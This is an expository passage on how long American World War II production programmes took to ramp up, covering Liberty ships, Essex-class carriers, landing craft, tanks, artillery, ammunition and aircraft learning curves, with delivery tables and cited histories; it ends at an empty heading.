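Yards that started before Pearl Harbor delivered most of the Liberty ships of 1942. According to Bourneuf's keel dates and yearly deliveries for each yard, the nine yards that laid their first Liberty keel in 1941 delivered 503 of the 542 Liberty ships of 1942, or 93 percent. They still delivered 78 percent in 1943.

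Yards that laid their first Liberty keel in 1942 contributed little that year unless they had already built ships for Britain. One yard in Richmond, California, which had built 30 ships for Britain, began Liberty ships in May 1942 and delivered 30 of them by December. Four new yards in Georgia and Florida laid their first keels between May and August 1942 and delivered no ships until 1943. Marinship, near San Francisco, was quicker. It laid its first keel in late June and delivered five ships by the end of the year. Money committed after Pearl Harbor therefore added few ships in 1942, just as it added few aircraft from new plants.

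### Days per ship

The average time from keel laying to delivery fell from about 240 days to about 42 in two years. Bourneuf reproduces monthly figures from the American Bureau of Shipping, which inspected the ships.

| Month | Yards delivering | Liberty ships delivered | Average days, keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 2 | 236 |
| March 1942 | 5 | 16 | 218 |
| June 1942 | 9 | 51 | 122 |
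| September 1942 | 10 | 67 | 70 |
| December 1942 | 12 | 82 | 55 |
| May 1943 | 15 | 120 | 58 |
| September 1943 | 12 | 106 | 42 |
| December 1943 | 12 | 118 | 42 |
| June 1944 | 10 | 55 | 51 |
| December 1944 | 8 | 44 | 49 |

The table leaves out Liberty hulls completed as tankers or coal carriers. The Commission's averages are close to the table's, at 122 days for June 1942 and 39.2 for December 1943. The contracts allowed 210 days, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30, 1943* (1944).

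Build times varied widely between yards. Over the whole programme, the second yard at Richmond averaged 41 days per ship, while Walsh-Kaiser in Providence, which built only 11, averaged 209. The overall average rose from 53 days in January 1943 to 62 in February, probably because the number of yards delivering was still growing and new yards were finishing their first, slow ships.

Part of the fall in build time came from moving work off the slipway and doing it before the keel was laid, when it didn't count. A Richmond yard set the record in November 1942, when it launched the *Robert E. Peary* four days and 15 hours after laying the keel. Before then, workers had done 152,000 feet of welding on large sections of the hull, leaving 57,800 feet for the slipway. The days from keel to delivery therefore measure how long a ship occupied the yard's scarcest space, and are much less useful for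 measuring the time from the first cut steel plate to the finished ship. The Commission also credited the use of welding instead of riveting, a design that hardly changed, and the simplification of jobs for a workforce of whom more than 90 percent had to be trained.

Output rose without new yards because each ship spent less time on the slipway. Twelve yards delivered 82 Liberty ships in December 1942, and twelve delivered 118 a year later.

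### From the announcement to the peak

Liberty ship deliveries reached 10 percent of their monthly peak 13 months after January 1941, 50 percent after 20 months, 90 percent after 27 months and the peak of 120 ships after 28 months. The climb from 10 to 90 percent took 14 months, compared with 33 months for all military aircraft. However, the aircraft total combines many designs whose production ramped up at different times, while the Liberty yards built a single design.

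The programme looked like a failure for much of this period. Time (1942) reported that in April 1942, 15 months after the announcement, yards had delivered 36 cargo ships, less than half the tonnage needed, and that the officials in charge were facing sharp criticism. In May 1943 the yards delivered 176 ships of all types.

Merchant ship deliveries in 1942 came to 8.1 million tons, just above Roosevelt's goal of 8 million. In 1943 they exceeded even the raised goal of 18.9 million. Aircraft factories missed their goals in both years. The merchant fleet grew more slowly than deliveries because submarines were sinking ships. American-controlled tonnage was nearly 12 million in December 1941 and about 11.75 million in July 1942, even though yards were by then delivering about 70 ships a month. By July 1943 it had reached about 20 million.

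Liberty ship deliveries fell after May 1943 because the Commission was moving yards to other work. The yards had not reached their limit, and they cut the average building time from 58 days to 42 by September. The Commission wanted military transports and the faster Victory ship, for which industry could by then make enough turbines and gears. A shortage of materials also held output down. By the end of 1942 the Commission considered that steel and equipment, rather than slipways, limited production.

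The peak for the whole merchant programme depends on the measure. Yards completed 1,017 vessels in the second half of 1943 and 864 in the first half of 1944, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1944* (1944), which attributes the fall to the change of types and to military conversions. The best month was probably December 1943, 35 months after the announcement, when Liberty deliveries were almost back at their record and yards were completing more ships of other types than in the spring. By the weight of the ships themselves, however, the yards built more in 1944 than in 1943, because military vessels are heavy for the cargo they carry.

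### The Two-Ocean Navy Act and the carriers

Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act in July 1940, a month after France fell. The act raised the authorized size of the fleet by about 70 percent, or some 1.3 million tons, but did not fund the ships. The money came in the appropriation of 9 September 1940, and the Navy signed contracts for a large part of the programme the same day, including eight *Essex*-class carriers. It had ordered the first three carriers of the class in early July under previous laws. The *Essex* carriers were about 27,000 tons, had room for some 90 aircraft, and were the main carriers of the later Pacific war.

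| Carrier and yard | Contract | Keel laid | Launched | Commissioned | Months, contract to keel | Months, keel to commissioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Essex*, Newport News | July 1940 | April 1941 | July 1942 | December 1942 | 9 | 20 |
| *Lexington*, Quincy | September 1940 | July 1941 | September 1942 | February 1943 | 10 | 19 |
| *Yorktown*, Newport News | July 1940 | December 1941 | January 1943 | April 1943 | 17 | 16 |
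| *Bunker Hill*, Quincy | September 1940 | September 1941 | December 1942 | May 1943 | 12 | 20 |
| *Intrepid*, Newport News | July 1940 | December 1941 | April 1943 | August 1943 | 17 | 20 |
| *Wasp*, Quincy | September 1940 | March 1942 | August 1943 | November 1943 | 18 | 20 |
| *Hornet*, Newport News | September 1940 | August 1942 | August 1943 | November 1943 | 23 | 15 |
| *Franklin*, Newport News | September 1940 | December 1942 | October 1943 | January 1944 | 27 | 13 |
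| *Hancock*, Quincy | September 1940 | January 1943 | January 1944 | April 1944 | 28 | 15 |
| *Ticonderoga*, Newport News | September 1940 | February 1943 | February 1944 | May 1944 | 29 | 15 |
| *Randolph*, Newport News | September 1940 | May 1943 | June 1944 | October 1944 | 32 | 17 |

The table gives only months because general naval histories differ by a few days on some of these ships.

The two yards became somewhat faster at building carriers. The first carrier took 20 months from keel laying to commissioning (its formal entry into naval service), and later ones took 13 to 17. Build time fell by about a quarter, compared with more than four fifths for the Liberty ship.

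The wait before building started varied far more, from 9 months to 32. Few slipways or docks in the country could hold a ship of this size, and a yard had to clear one before it could lay a new keel. Newport News launched *Essex* in July 1942 and laid the keel of *Hornet* in August. It launched *Yorktown* in January 1943 and began *Ticonderoga* in February, then launched *Intrepid* in April and began *Randolph* in May. Quincy launched *Bunker Hill* in December 1942 and began *Hancock* in January. Only one of the eleven carriers was ready by the end of 1942, though an official who knew in 1940 that a carrier took 20 months to build could have expected all of them by then. The last joined the fleet 49 months after its contract.

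The Navy commissioned one *Essex*-class carrier in 1942, six in 1943, seven in 1944 and three more before Japan surrendered. Deliveries were too infrequent for a peak month to mean much, but the peak year, 1944, fell 42 to 53 months after the act. Navy yards built three of the 1944 carriers under contracts signed after Pearl Harbor. One, *Shangri-La*, took 25 months from its August 1942 contract to commissioning, four fewer than *Essex*.

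In 1943 the Navy commissioned nine light carriers converted from cruisers already under construction, more than the number of large carriers it commissioned that year. Conversion avoided the wait for a slipway, but each light carrier carried only about a third as many aircraft as a large one.

### Ships ordered later and built faster

The Navy also bought small carriers in bulk. In the summer of 1942 the Maritime Commission ordered 50 escort carriers, slow ships that carried about 28 aircraft each, from Henry Kaiser's yard in Vancouver, Washington. The yard had laid its first Liberty ship keel that April, and it stopped after 10 Liberty ships to make room for naval work. It delivered the first escort carrier in July 1943, 13 months after the order, and the other 49 within the following year. *Randolph*, which the Navy had ordered almost two years before the escort carriers, was still unfinished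 when the last of them was delivered.

Destroyer escorts, small and cheap warships for protecting convoys against submarines, were also ordered later than the big carriers. Roosevelt approved 50 for Britain in August 1941, and the Navy ordered hundreds more after Pearl Harbor. Yards laid the first keels early in 1942 and commissioned the first ships in January 1943, 17 months after the approval. The ships could have been built faster, but landing craft and merchant ships had priority for steel and engines through much of 1942. Output then rose quickly, to about 300 ships in 1943, most of them in the second half. By that autumn the submarine threat had receded and the Navy began to cancel orders, eventually taking 563 of the roughly 1,000 ships it had ordered. Output therefore peaked in late 1943, again because the customer cut its orders.

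Landing craft had the shortest lag. The largest type, the LST, was a 328-foot ship that could run onto a beach and unload tanks through its bow. Naval architects sketched it in November 1941, and Congress authorized construction in February 1942. Yards laid the first keel in June, and about two dozen LSTs were in service by the end of the year. Each took about four months to build in 1943 and about two by the end of the war. Yards far inland could build LSTs and send them down the Mississippi, so the ships did not have to wait for the few large coastal slipways.

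| Ship | Starting date | First delivery | Highest output | Months to first | Months to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ship | January 1941 | December 1941 | 120 in May 1943 | 11 | 28 |
| *Essex*-class carrier | July 1940 | December 1942 | 7 in 1944 | 29 | 42 to 53 |
| Escort carrier (Kaiser) | Summer 1942 | July 1943 | 50 in the year to July 1944 | 13 | 25 or less |
| Destroyer escort | August 1941 | January 1943 | About 300 in 1943 | 17 | 28 or less |
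| LST and other landing craft | February 1942 | Late 1942 | First peak early 1943, a higher one in 1944 | 8 to 10 | About 12 to the first peak |

The figures in the naval rows come from general histories and are less exact than those in the Liberty row. Still, the simple ships all reached high output in less time than the Navy needed to get a single *Essex*. Their builders had several advantages, including small hulls, machinery that industry could supply and many yards able to do the work, so the table cannot isolate the effect of a standard design. The *Essex* class also had a standard design, but that did little to speed up the ships waiting for a slipway.

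Combatant ship deliveries peaked in 1943, since the Navy received fewer in 1944, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). Landing craft output, however, rose in 1944. It had dropped after the first orders were complete, but then the services sharply raised their requirements for that year's invasions. The Board counted landing craft among the programmes in trouble from January to May, because diesel engines and bearings were short and the time between planning and expected delivery was extremely brief. The Board sent staff to the shipyards to speed up components, and the programme was on schedule by the end of June. This second expansion took about half a year even though the yards and the design already existed.

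## How long did tanks, guns and ammunition take?

American tank deliveries peaked in December 1942, 30 months after Congress voted the first large rearmament money in June 1940. Rifle and machine-gun cartridges peaked 37 months after the same vote, and heavy artillery shells 58 months after it. Total munitions output peaked in November 1943, after 41 months, a little sooner than aircraft. The peaks of individual weapons were more than two years apart, largely because the army kept changing what it ordered. The timing varied much less at half of peak output, which most programmes reached 25 to 27 months after June 1940.

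The monthly figures come from Crawford and Cook (1952), *Procurement*, a draft statistical volume for the army's official history. They are in standard dollars, which value each item delivered at a fixed price for its type, so the totals follow physical output. Actual payments would have understated the growth in output, because the War Department's index of contract prices fell by 31 percent between January 1942 and August 1945. The monthly series for each type of weapon begins in January 1942, so only yearly counts cover the slow start of production before then.

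| Deliveries in the month, millions of standard dollars | Tanks | Light and medium artillery | Cartridges | Heavy shells | All War Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1942 | 56 | 17 | 11 | 9 | 742 |
| July 1942 | 131 | 73 | 53 | 23 | 1,634 |
| December 1942 | 261 | 117 | 70 | 23 | 2,484 |
| July 1943 | 190 | 105 | 110 | 10 | 2,747 |
| December 1943 | 102 | 90 | 71 | 13 | 3,110 |
| July 1944 | 106 | 48 | 32 | 33 | 2,954 |
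| December 1944 | 160 | 47 | 32 | 54 | 3,077 |
| April 1945 | 146 | 45 | 49 | 83 | 3,105 |

Lags in this section start in June 1940 unless another date is given. On June 26, Congress appropriated money specifically for expediting production.

### The Detroit tank plant

Crawford and Cook count only six medium tanks produced in the United States up to the end of 1940, compared with 325 light tanks. A maker of railway cars had been building the light tanks under an order from 1939. For medium tanks, the army turned to the car company Chrysler. Before he had ever seen a tank, Chrysler's president, K. T. Keller, had said that the company could build them.

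*15 Aug 1940*, by Chanter, Chen and colleagues, dates the plant contract to that day. Under the contract, the government would own the factory and Chrysler would run it. The paper calls it the country's first plant on these terms, which is doubtful because the army had signed a similar contract for a powder plant in July. Builders began preparing farmland north of Detroit on 11 September and started on the steel frame two months later. They worked through the winter, when the ground turned to deep mud.

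Chrysler delivered its first tank, a 30-ton M3, on 24 April 1941, according to WKAR's *First M3 Tank Rolls Out in Detroit* (2026). That was eight months after the contract and seven after work began on the site. Ford, by comparison, took 17 months from ground-breaking to the first bomber at Willow Run. A tank has far fewer parts than a four-engine bomber, and much of the work, such as machining castings and assembling gearboxes, was familiar to a car company.

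Volume output came long after the first tank. Factories across the country delivered only 1,342 M3 medium tanks in 1941. Chrysler switched to the M4 Sherman during 1942, and its plant's wartime output peaked that December at 896 M4s, according to WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant file photo*, a page on the enthusiasts' website for which Chanter and colleagues also write. The peak came 28 months after the contract and 20 months after the first tank.

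WKAR puts the plant's wartime total at more than 22,000 tanks, a quarter of the 88,410 that Crawford and Cook give for the country.

### The national peak and the cut in tank orders

National deliveries also peaked in December 1942, at $261 million. They halved to $133 million in January, probably because factories had rushed to finish tanks before the end of the year and had fewer left to deliver. The two months average $197 million, close to the $194 million of April 1943, the highest month after January. Output seems to have levelled off sometime between December 1942 and April 1943, 30 to 34 months after June 1940. The lag to half of the peak is 25 months whether December or April counts as the peak.

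Roosevelt's call for 45,000 tanks in 1942 gave contractors and officials a reason to hurry. The Army Service Forces' *Statistical Review, World War II* claims that the army met this goal, counting self-propelled guns on tank chassis. But Crawford and Cook list only 24,997 tanks and 11,420 self-propelled weapons of every kind, many of them on trucks or half-tracks. Even counting all of these, the total is 36,417, or 81 percent of the goal.

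| Tanks delivered | To end of 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 325 | 2,591 | 10,947 | 8,212 | 4,043 | 2,801 |
| Medium | 6 | 1,461 | 14,049 | 21,250 | 13,468 | 6,793 |
| Heavy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 54 | 2,374 |
| All | 331 | 4,052 | 24,997 | 29,497 | 17,565 | 11,968 |

Factories delivered more tanks in 1943 than in 1942, but most of them in the first eight months of the year. Monthly deliveries fell from $174 million in August to $102 million in October, by which time Ford and several other companies had stopped building M4s. By February 1944 deliveries were $78 million, 30 percent of the peak.

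The army cut its orders because it had planned for a much larger tank force than it raised. According to general histories of the army, planners in 1941 expected to need 61 armoured divisions, but the army eventually formed 16. Late in 1942, after a dispute over how much the economy could produce, the military chiefs cut the 1943 production programme, reducing weapons for the ground forces more than aircraft and ships. In September 1943 the army also reduced the number of tanks in most armoured divisions from 390 to 263. Once the divisions had their equipment, the factories only had to replace losses and supply the Allies.

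The cut proved too deep when the army lost more tanks than it had expected after the landings in France. Deliveries climbed back to $172 million in March 1945. The recovery took 13 months from the low point and reached only two thirds of the old peak, although the plants already existed and the M4 was in its third year of production. The army raised its orders in steps, so the 13 months do not reflect factory response time alone. But the War Production Board complained that the 1944 cutbacks had scattered workers whom the plants could not quickly bring back.

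Heavy tanks took much longer. Factories delivered 50 of the new M26s in 1944 and 2,189 in 1945, too late for most to see combat.

### Guns

| Type of gun | Months to 50% of peak | Months to 90% | Months to peak | Peak month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and medium artillery | 25 | 30 | 30 | December 1942 |
| Small arms, including machine guns | 27 | 41 | 41 | November 1943 |
| Heavy artillery | 43 | 56 | 57 | March 1945 |

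Light and medium artillery followed the same course as tanks. The Army Service Forces kept deliveries high until the summer of 1943, when they had filled the shortages, and then ordered only what the troops needed. Some designs also became obsolete. Factories delivered 11,812 37-millimetre anti-tank guns in 1942, 4,298 in 1943 and none afterwards, because German tank armour had become too thick for them.

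Small arms took longer because the army changed its rifles in the middle of the expansion. Plants needed new tools for the newly adopted Garand, a self-loading rifle, and then the army added the carbine, a lighter weapon that needed its own factories. Factories delivered five carbines in 1941, about 116,000 in 1942 and nearly 3 million in 1943. Combined deliveries of rifles and carbines peaked in the last quarter of 1943, when 68 percent were carbines.

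Simple weapons could reach large-scale production much faster. The bazooka, a tube that fires a rocket at a tank, first went into production in 1942, and factories delivered more than 67,000 that year.

Heavy guns peaked last. The army received 62 in 1941, 647 in 1942, 2,660 in 1943 and 3,284 in 1944. Deliveries rose almost continuously until the spring of 1945, so the 57 months to peak reflect a programme that the army kept enlarging.

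### From ammonia to a loaded shell

An artillery round contains two kinds of explosive. Smokeless powder burns to drive the shell out of the barrel, and a high explosive, usually TNT, bursts the shell at the target. Factories need nitric acid to make both. They make the acid from ammonia, and the ammonia from hydrogen and atmospheric nitrogen.

To make powder, workers treat cotton or wood pulp with nitric and sulphuric acid, knead the product with solvents, press it into grains and dry out the solvents. To make TNT, they treat toluene with the same acids in three stages. Toluene was a by-product of coke ovens, and from 1941 oil refineries made it as well. Other factories forge steel into hollow shell bodies and machine them to size, while others make brass cartridge cases, primers and fuzes. At a loading plant, workers melt the TNT, pour it into the body and let it cool without leaving cavities,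 then assemble the round. The army test-fires samples from each batch. A round can't be finished if any part is missing, so a shortage of fuzes could leave loading lines idle even with plenty of TNT in store.

Engineering firms could make shell bodies because forging and machining resembled their peacetime work. Powder, TNT and loading plants, however, needed large, remote sites, and their products had almost no peacetime market, so companies did not want to own them. DuPont, the largest powder maker, had also faced a Senate investigation in the 1930s into its First World War profits. The government therefore paid for the plants and kept ownership, and private companies designed and ran them for a fee.

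This arrangement covered a large share of the army's factories. According to the Army Service Forces, between July 1940 and August 1945 the War Department spent $3.2 billion building industrial plants that it owned and about $1.8 billion on their machinery. It sponsored another $3 billion of plants and equipment through the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed factories. These sums include aircraft, tank and gun plants as well as ammunition plants.

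Histories of individual plants show how quickly ammunition production began. DuPont signed a contract for a powder plant at Charlestown, Indiana, in July 1940, and the Hercules Powder Company signed one for a plant at Radford, Virginia, in August. Both plants made their first powder around April 1941, eight or nine months after the contracts. Remington broke ground for a cartridge plant at Lake City, Missouri, in December 1940 and made the first cartridges in the autumn of 1941. The first output of these plants took about as long as the first tank in Detroit.

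These dates are for the first production line at each site, and the other lines started later, one after another. The government's new ammonia plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, started production later still, in 1942. Until then, the powder and TNT plants depended mostly on ammonia from existing chemical works.

### Powder and cartridges

The army's delivery statistics count finished rounds, not powder, so the peak of powder production has to be estimated from ammunition deliveries. Deliveries of all gun ammunition, from pistol cartridges to the heaviest shells, rose from $61 million in January 1942 to $175 million in July. They reached $276 million in October 1943 and peaked at $331 million in April 1945. If powder output kept pace with deliveries, it passed half of its peak around July 1942, after 25 months, and peaked in early 1945. The estimate of the later date is weak, because heavy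 shells and cartridges contain different amounts of powder per dollar, and loading plants also drew on stocks.

The lags are firmer for rifle and machine-gun cartridges. Plants delivered 168 million rounds of the two main calibres, .30 and .50, in the second half of 1940, 783 million in 1941, 8 billion in 1942 and 15.8 billion in 1943. The monthly value of small-arms ammunition deliveries was a tenth of its peak in January 1942, 19 months after the funding. It passed half in September 1942, at 27 months, and 90 percent in June 1943, at 36 months, then peaked a month later at $110 million.

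Cartridge deliveries fell as steeply as they had risen. By August 1944 the army was taking $30 million worth a month, about a quarter of the peak. At the start of the war, it had no combat experience to use in calculating its needs. According to the Army Service Forces, officers set ammunition replacement rates by estimating how much troops would fire, then corrected them as reports came in from the front. The early estimates for cartridges were evidently too high, and the plants had filled the depots by the time the army found out.

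### Heavy shells

The estimates were too low for heavy artillery, which the army defined as calibres from 4.5 inches to 240 millimetres. Deliveries of heavy shells rose to about $23 million a month by the summer of 1942 and stayed there until December. Most of these shells were for an old gun, the 155-millimetre howitzer of 1917–18, which accounted for 3 million of the 3.6 million high-explosive rounds delivered that year for howitzers of that calibre. Western armies ran short of 155-millimetre shells again after 2022.

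Deliveries fell after a single high month in January 1943, and by November they were down to $8 million. The January figure may reflect a change in the records, because the army accepted some artillery ammunition before its test firing was complete until the end of 1942, then stopped. Light and medium shells show the same jump in January and fall in February.

| 155-mm howitzer, high-explosive rounds delivered (thousands) | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945, to August |
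|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the model of 1917–18 | 2,968 | 748 | 36 | 141 |
| For the new M1 howitzer | 677 | 2,123 | 5,408 | 5,864 |
| Both | 3,645 | 2,871 | 5,444 | 6,005 |

The army reversed course in 1944 because commanders were using longer and heavier bombardments than the planners had allowed for. The War Production Board reports that the fighting on the German border that autumn was also much harder than anyone had expected. Deliveries of heavy shells rose from $8 million in November 1943 to $43 million in October 1944 and $83 million in April 1945.

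Heavy shell output reached half of its peak 52 months after June 1940 and its peak after 58 months. These are the longest lags among the army's main programmes, but they mostly reflect how late the army asked for the shells. The rise from the low of November 1943 is a better guide to what an experienced ammunition industry could do. Output reached half of its peak in 11 months and its peak, a tenfold increase, in 17. The industry already had shell designs, powder plants and trained workers. Part of the rise also came from loading lines that had stood idle since 1943, which a new industry would not have had.

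Even the 17 months are a lower bound, because the army began to cut its schedules as soon as Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. At the end of March it had still planned to take almost 20 percent more supplies of all kinds per month in 1945 than in 1944. Light and medium artillery shells also peaked in April 1945, at $199 million, for the same reason.

### All munitions together

The War Production Board combined aircraft, ships, guns, ammunition, vehicles and other equipment into a monthly index of munitions output. The index peaked in November 1943, 41 months after June 1940 and 23 months after Pearl Harbor. *Industrial Mobilization* likewise places the peak in late 1943 and early 1944.

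Munitions output stayed nearly flat at its peak. It exceeded $5 billion in every month from the summer of 1943 to the end of 1944, and the 1944 total was $61.3 billion, an average of $5.1 billion a month. War Department deliveries, which leave out most of the ships, stayed between $9.0 and $9.3 billion a quarter from October 1943 to June 1945.

Output was nearly flat around its peak, so the peak month depends on what the total includes. War Department deliveries peaked in March 1945, after 57 months, because heavy shells and guns were still increasing. The Board's index also counts ships, whose deliveries had fallen by then. War Department deliveries in March 1945 were less than 5 percent above those in December 1943, but that small difference moved the lag to peak by more than a year. The lag to 90 percent of peak is steadier. It was 40 months for the War Department, within a month of the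 lag to the Board's peak.

Crawford and Cook attribute the slowdown in 1943 to shortages of workers, materials and plant. By 1944 the Board considered materials and plant largely sufficient, and the services were cutting some programmes while enlarging others. Output of individual items therefore changed a lot even though the total was flat. Between July 1943 and April 1945, monthly deliveries of light and medium artillery fell by more than half, as did those of cartridges, while deliveries of heavy shells rose eightfold.

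Very different products reached half of their peak output at almost the same time. Tanks, light and medium artillery, gun ammunition as a whole and total War Department deliveries all did so in July 1942, 25 months after June 1940. Cartridges and small arms followed in September. Total aircraft output took 30 months from May 1940. Only the heavy guns and shells, which the army ordered in quantity much later, fall well outside this range. The timing is similar partly because all these programmes received most of their money in the same appropriations and competed for the same machine tools and steel, so the dates are not independent measurements.

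In the table below, first volume output means the first period in which deliveries reached about 10 percent of their peak. For powder, it means the start of the first new production line. The early dates for all munitions are based on War Department deliveries.

| Programme | Funding date | First volume output | Half of peak | Peak month | Months from funding to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | June 1940 | Second half of 1941 | July 1942 | December 1942 | 30 |
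| Smokeless powder (later dates estimated) | June 1940 | April 1941 | July 1942 | Early 1945 | 55 to 58 |
| Cartridges | June 1940 | About January 1942 | September 1942 | July 1943 | 37 |
| Heavy shells | June 1940 | By January 1942 | October 1944 | April 1945 | 58, or 17 from the low of November 1943 |
| All munitions, War Production Board index | June 1940 | Spring 1941 | July 1942 | November 1943 | 41, or 23 from Pearl Harbor |

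## Why did the ramps take so long, and could more money have shortened them?

Ramps took years because some jobs could not start until others had finished, and because new plants turned out their first products slowly. Money shortened the lag when it came early, as it did with the French and British aircraft orders. By 1942 the American government was ordering more weapons than the economy could make, and further orders mostly deepened the shortages. *The Requirement*, a chapter on American war planning in 1941, opens with a remark that General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, made in January 1942. He said that the army used to have plenty of time but no money, and "now we've got all the money and no time".

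### The stages of a ramp

Between the wars, military planners expected industrial mobilization to take 18 months, but many items took two to three years to reach full production (Hacker 2025, *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*). The planners counted from a single "M-Day", which *Industrial Mobilization* describes as roughly the day war is declared. Their estimate was close if counted from Pearl Harbor, since munitions output peaked 23 months later, but industry had already spent 18 months preparing before the attack.

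| Stage | Case | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a design | B-29, from start of design to first flight | 27 |
| Contracting | Army aircraft, from Roosevelt's call in May 1940 to the main contracts | 5 |
| Building and tooling a plant, up to its first product | Detroit tank plant, from start of work on the site | 7 |
| | Powder plants, from contract | 8 to 9 |
| | New aircraft assembly plants, average from start of construction | 18 |
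| Filling the plant with workers, materials and parts, up to full output | The same aircraft plants, average from first aircraft | 13 |

Some steps have to happen in order. A firm can't make dies and jigs (the shaped blocks that form parts and the frames that hold them in place) until engineers have settled the shape of the parts. It can't train assembly workers properly until it has a building and something to assemble. Most other steps can overlap, at some risk. For example, Boeing built a plant for the B-29 before the aircraft had flown.

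A late design decision can delay everything that depends on it. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model*, describes how the United States had to create a synthetic rubber industry after Japan cut off the rubber plantations of the Far East. Officials first had to choose among several kinds of rubber, and Standard Oil held out for recognition of its patents. A committee made the choice in September 1942. By May 1943 Standard Oil was running a plant for one of the main ingredients, and in 1944 synthetic rubber made up for the lost imports. The Big Inch oil pipeline, which used proven methods, was built faster. The government awarded the contracts in July 1942, workers laid the first pipe in August, and oil was flowing by February 1943.

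### A critical path

The example below is an invented aircraft plant. Its timings match the wartime averages of 18 months from the start of construction to the first aircraft and 31 months to full output.

| Job | Must wait for | Takes (months) | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | Nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Put up the building | Contract | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Design and make the tooling | Contract | 14 | 4 | 18 |
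| Obtain materials and parts | Contract | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Train the first crew | Building | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Install the tooling and build the first aircraft | All the jobs above | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Raise output to the full rate | First aircraft | 13 | 22 | 35 |

The jobs would take 56 months if done one after another. With overlap they take 35 months, the length of the longest sequence of jobs that depend on one another: contract, tooling, first aircraft and the climb to full output. Engineers call this the critical path, because a delay to any job on it delays the whole project.

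If the government pays for extra shifts and the builders finish three months sooner, full output still comes in month 35, because the tooling isn't ready. If it spends the money on tooling instead and saves four months there, full output comes only one month sooner, because the plant then has to wait for its first crew. Doing both saves four months. Letting the firm start on the building and the tooling before it signs the contract also saves four months, and costs very little. The War Department did part of this in August 1940, when it let aircraft makers buy tools and materials in advance. Even then, reaching full output takes another 13 months after the first aircraft.

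Tooling up a factory required machine tools, such as the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal. According to general histories, American output of these rose from roughly $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942 and then fell. Toolmakers could not expand on demand because they needed machine tools to make more of them. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that in October 1942 officials doubted factories could deliver more than 112,000 of the 131,000 aircraft the armed services wanted in 1943, because machine tools and aluminium shapes were short. The committee thought that diverting tools from other programmes might close the gap but would hold back essential work such as synthetic rubber. Factories delivered 85,433 aircraft that year.

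The United States built most of its war plants well before it made most of its weapons. General histories place the peak of war construction in the second half of 1942, a year or more before the munitions peak. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, revised 2013) reproduces two annual War Production Board series that fit this timing, one for munitions alone and one that adds construction and new facilities. The difference between them rose from $21.6 billion in 1941 to $34.5 billion in 1942, then fell to $23.4 billion in 1943 and $12.3 billion in 1944, when munitions output was still rising. These amounts look too large to be construction alone, since Rockoff cites an estimate of $29 billion for all manufacturing plant and equipment during the war, so only their timing is informative.

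### The climb after the first aircraft

New plants started slowly partly because their workers were inexperienced. In 1942 experienced aircraft workers spent much of their time training recruits, which lowered output per hour. Plants then worked faster as they built more.

Economists describe this with a learning curve, which relates the cost of one unit to the number that a plant has already made. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use the form

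c = c₀ × Z⁻ᵇ × e⁻ᵃᵗ.

Here c is the cost of a unit, c₀ a constant, Z the total number made so far (called experience), and t the time in months. b measures how strongly cost falls with experience, and a measures how fast it falls with time regardless of output, for example because methods improve across the whole economy. These effects are hard to separate in peacetime, because output usually grows steadily and experience rises with time. During the war, output rose quickly and then dropped. Ford's output of the M-20 armoured car, for instance, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then fell sharply, while the labour needed for each car kept falling.

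| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Further fall per month | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products, at two dates each | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 groups of War Department purchases | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

The percentages per doubling follow from Lafond and colleagues' estimates of b. They conclude that, on average, experience and time each explain about half of the fall in costs. Their result for contract prices is fragile, because the effect of experience disappears when they let each group of purchases have its own time trend.

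At a 14 percent reduction per doubling of cumulative output, hours per aircraft fall by about 65 percent over the seven doublings between a plant's tenth aircraft and its 1,280th. The same workforce can then build aircraft almost three times as fast. A government can pay for a second plant, but that plant has to work through its own first thousand aircraft, even if it borrows some experienced staff. Money is even less able to speed up the part of the improvement that comes with time.

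These estimates may overstate the effect of experience. The army and navy gave more orders to plants that were already good at building aircraft, so a plant may have built many aircraft because it was efficient, rather than become efficient by building many. Lafond and colleagues assume that military need, not cost, determined demand, and they admit that this assumption is less secure for individual firms. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) shows that this is a real problem for aircraft, which supply 124 of the 152 labour series used by Lafond and colleagues. Plants that accumulated the most output were already more productive than others in the preceding twelve months.

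Ilzetzki uses the monthly reports that aircraft makers sent to the Army Air Forces, which give the hours of labour that went into the last aircraft delivered each month. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, or 204 combinations of plant and model. To find orders that didn't depend on a plant's own efficiency, he sorts aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers. He then predicts a plant's output of a fighter model, for example, from the number of fighters that all other plants delivered that month. He assumes that strategy determined how many fighters the country wanted, while efficiency affected only which plant got the order. He compares plants within the same month and adjusts for lasting differences between them.

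A plant that received 1 percent more demand than others raised its output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was similar on a broader measure that also counts floor space and how intensively the plant used it. Most of the extra output therefore had to come from more labour and floor space. Adding floor space also took time, as plants' investment spending was closely correlated with their floor space nine months later.

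The gain was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had been working closest to their limits early in the war. These plants were more likely to switch from building aircraft almost by hand to moving them along a production line. They also passed more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down better than other plants. Ilzetzki's findings suggest that heavy orders can push a full factory to find better methods and so produce more. But he compares plants with one another, and his method cannot measure how much national output would have grown if the government had raised orders for all of them at once, because they would have competed for the same aluminium.

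### The feasibility dispute

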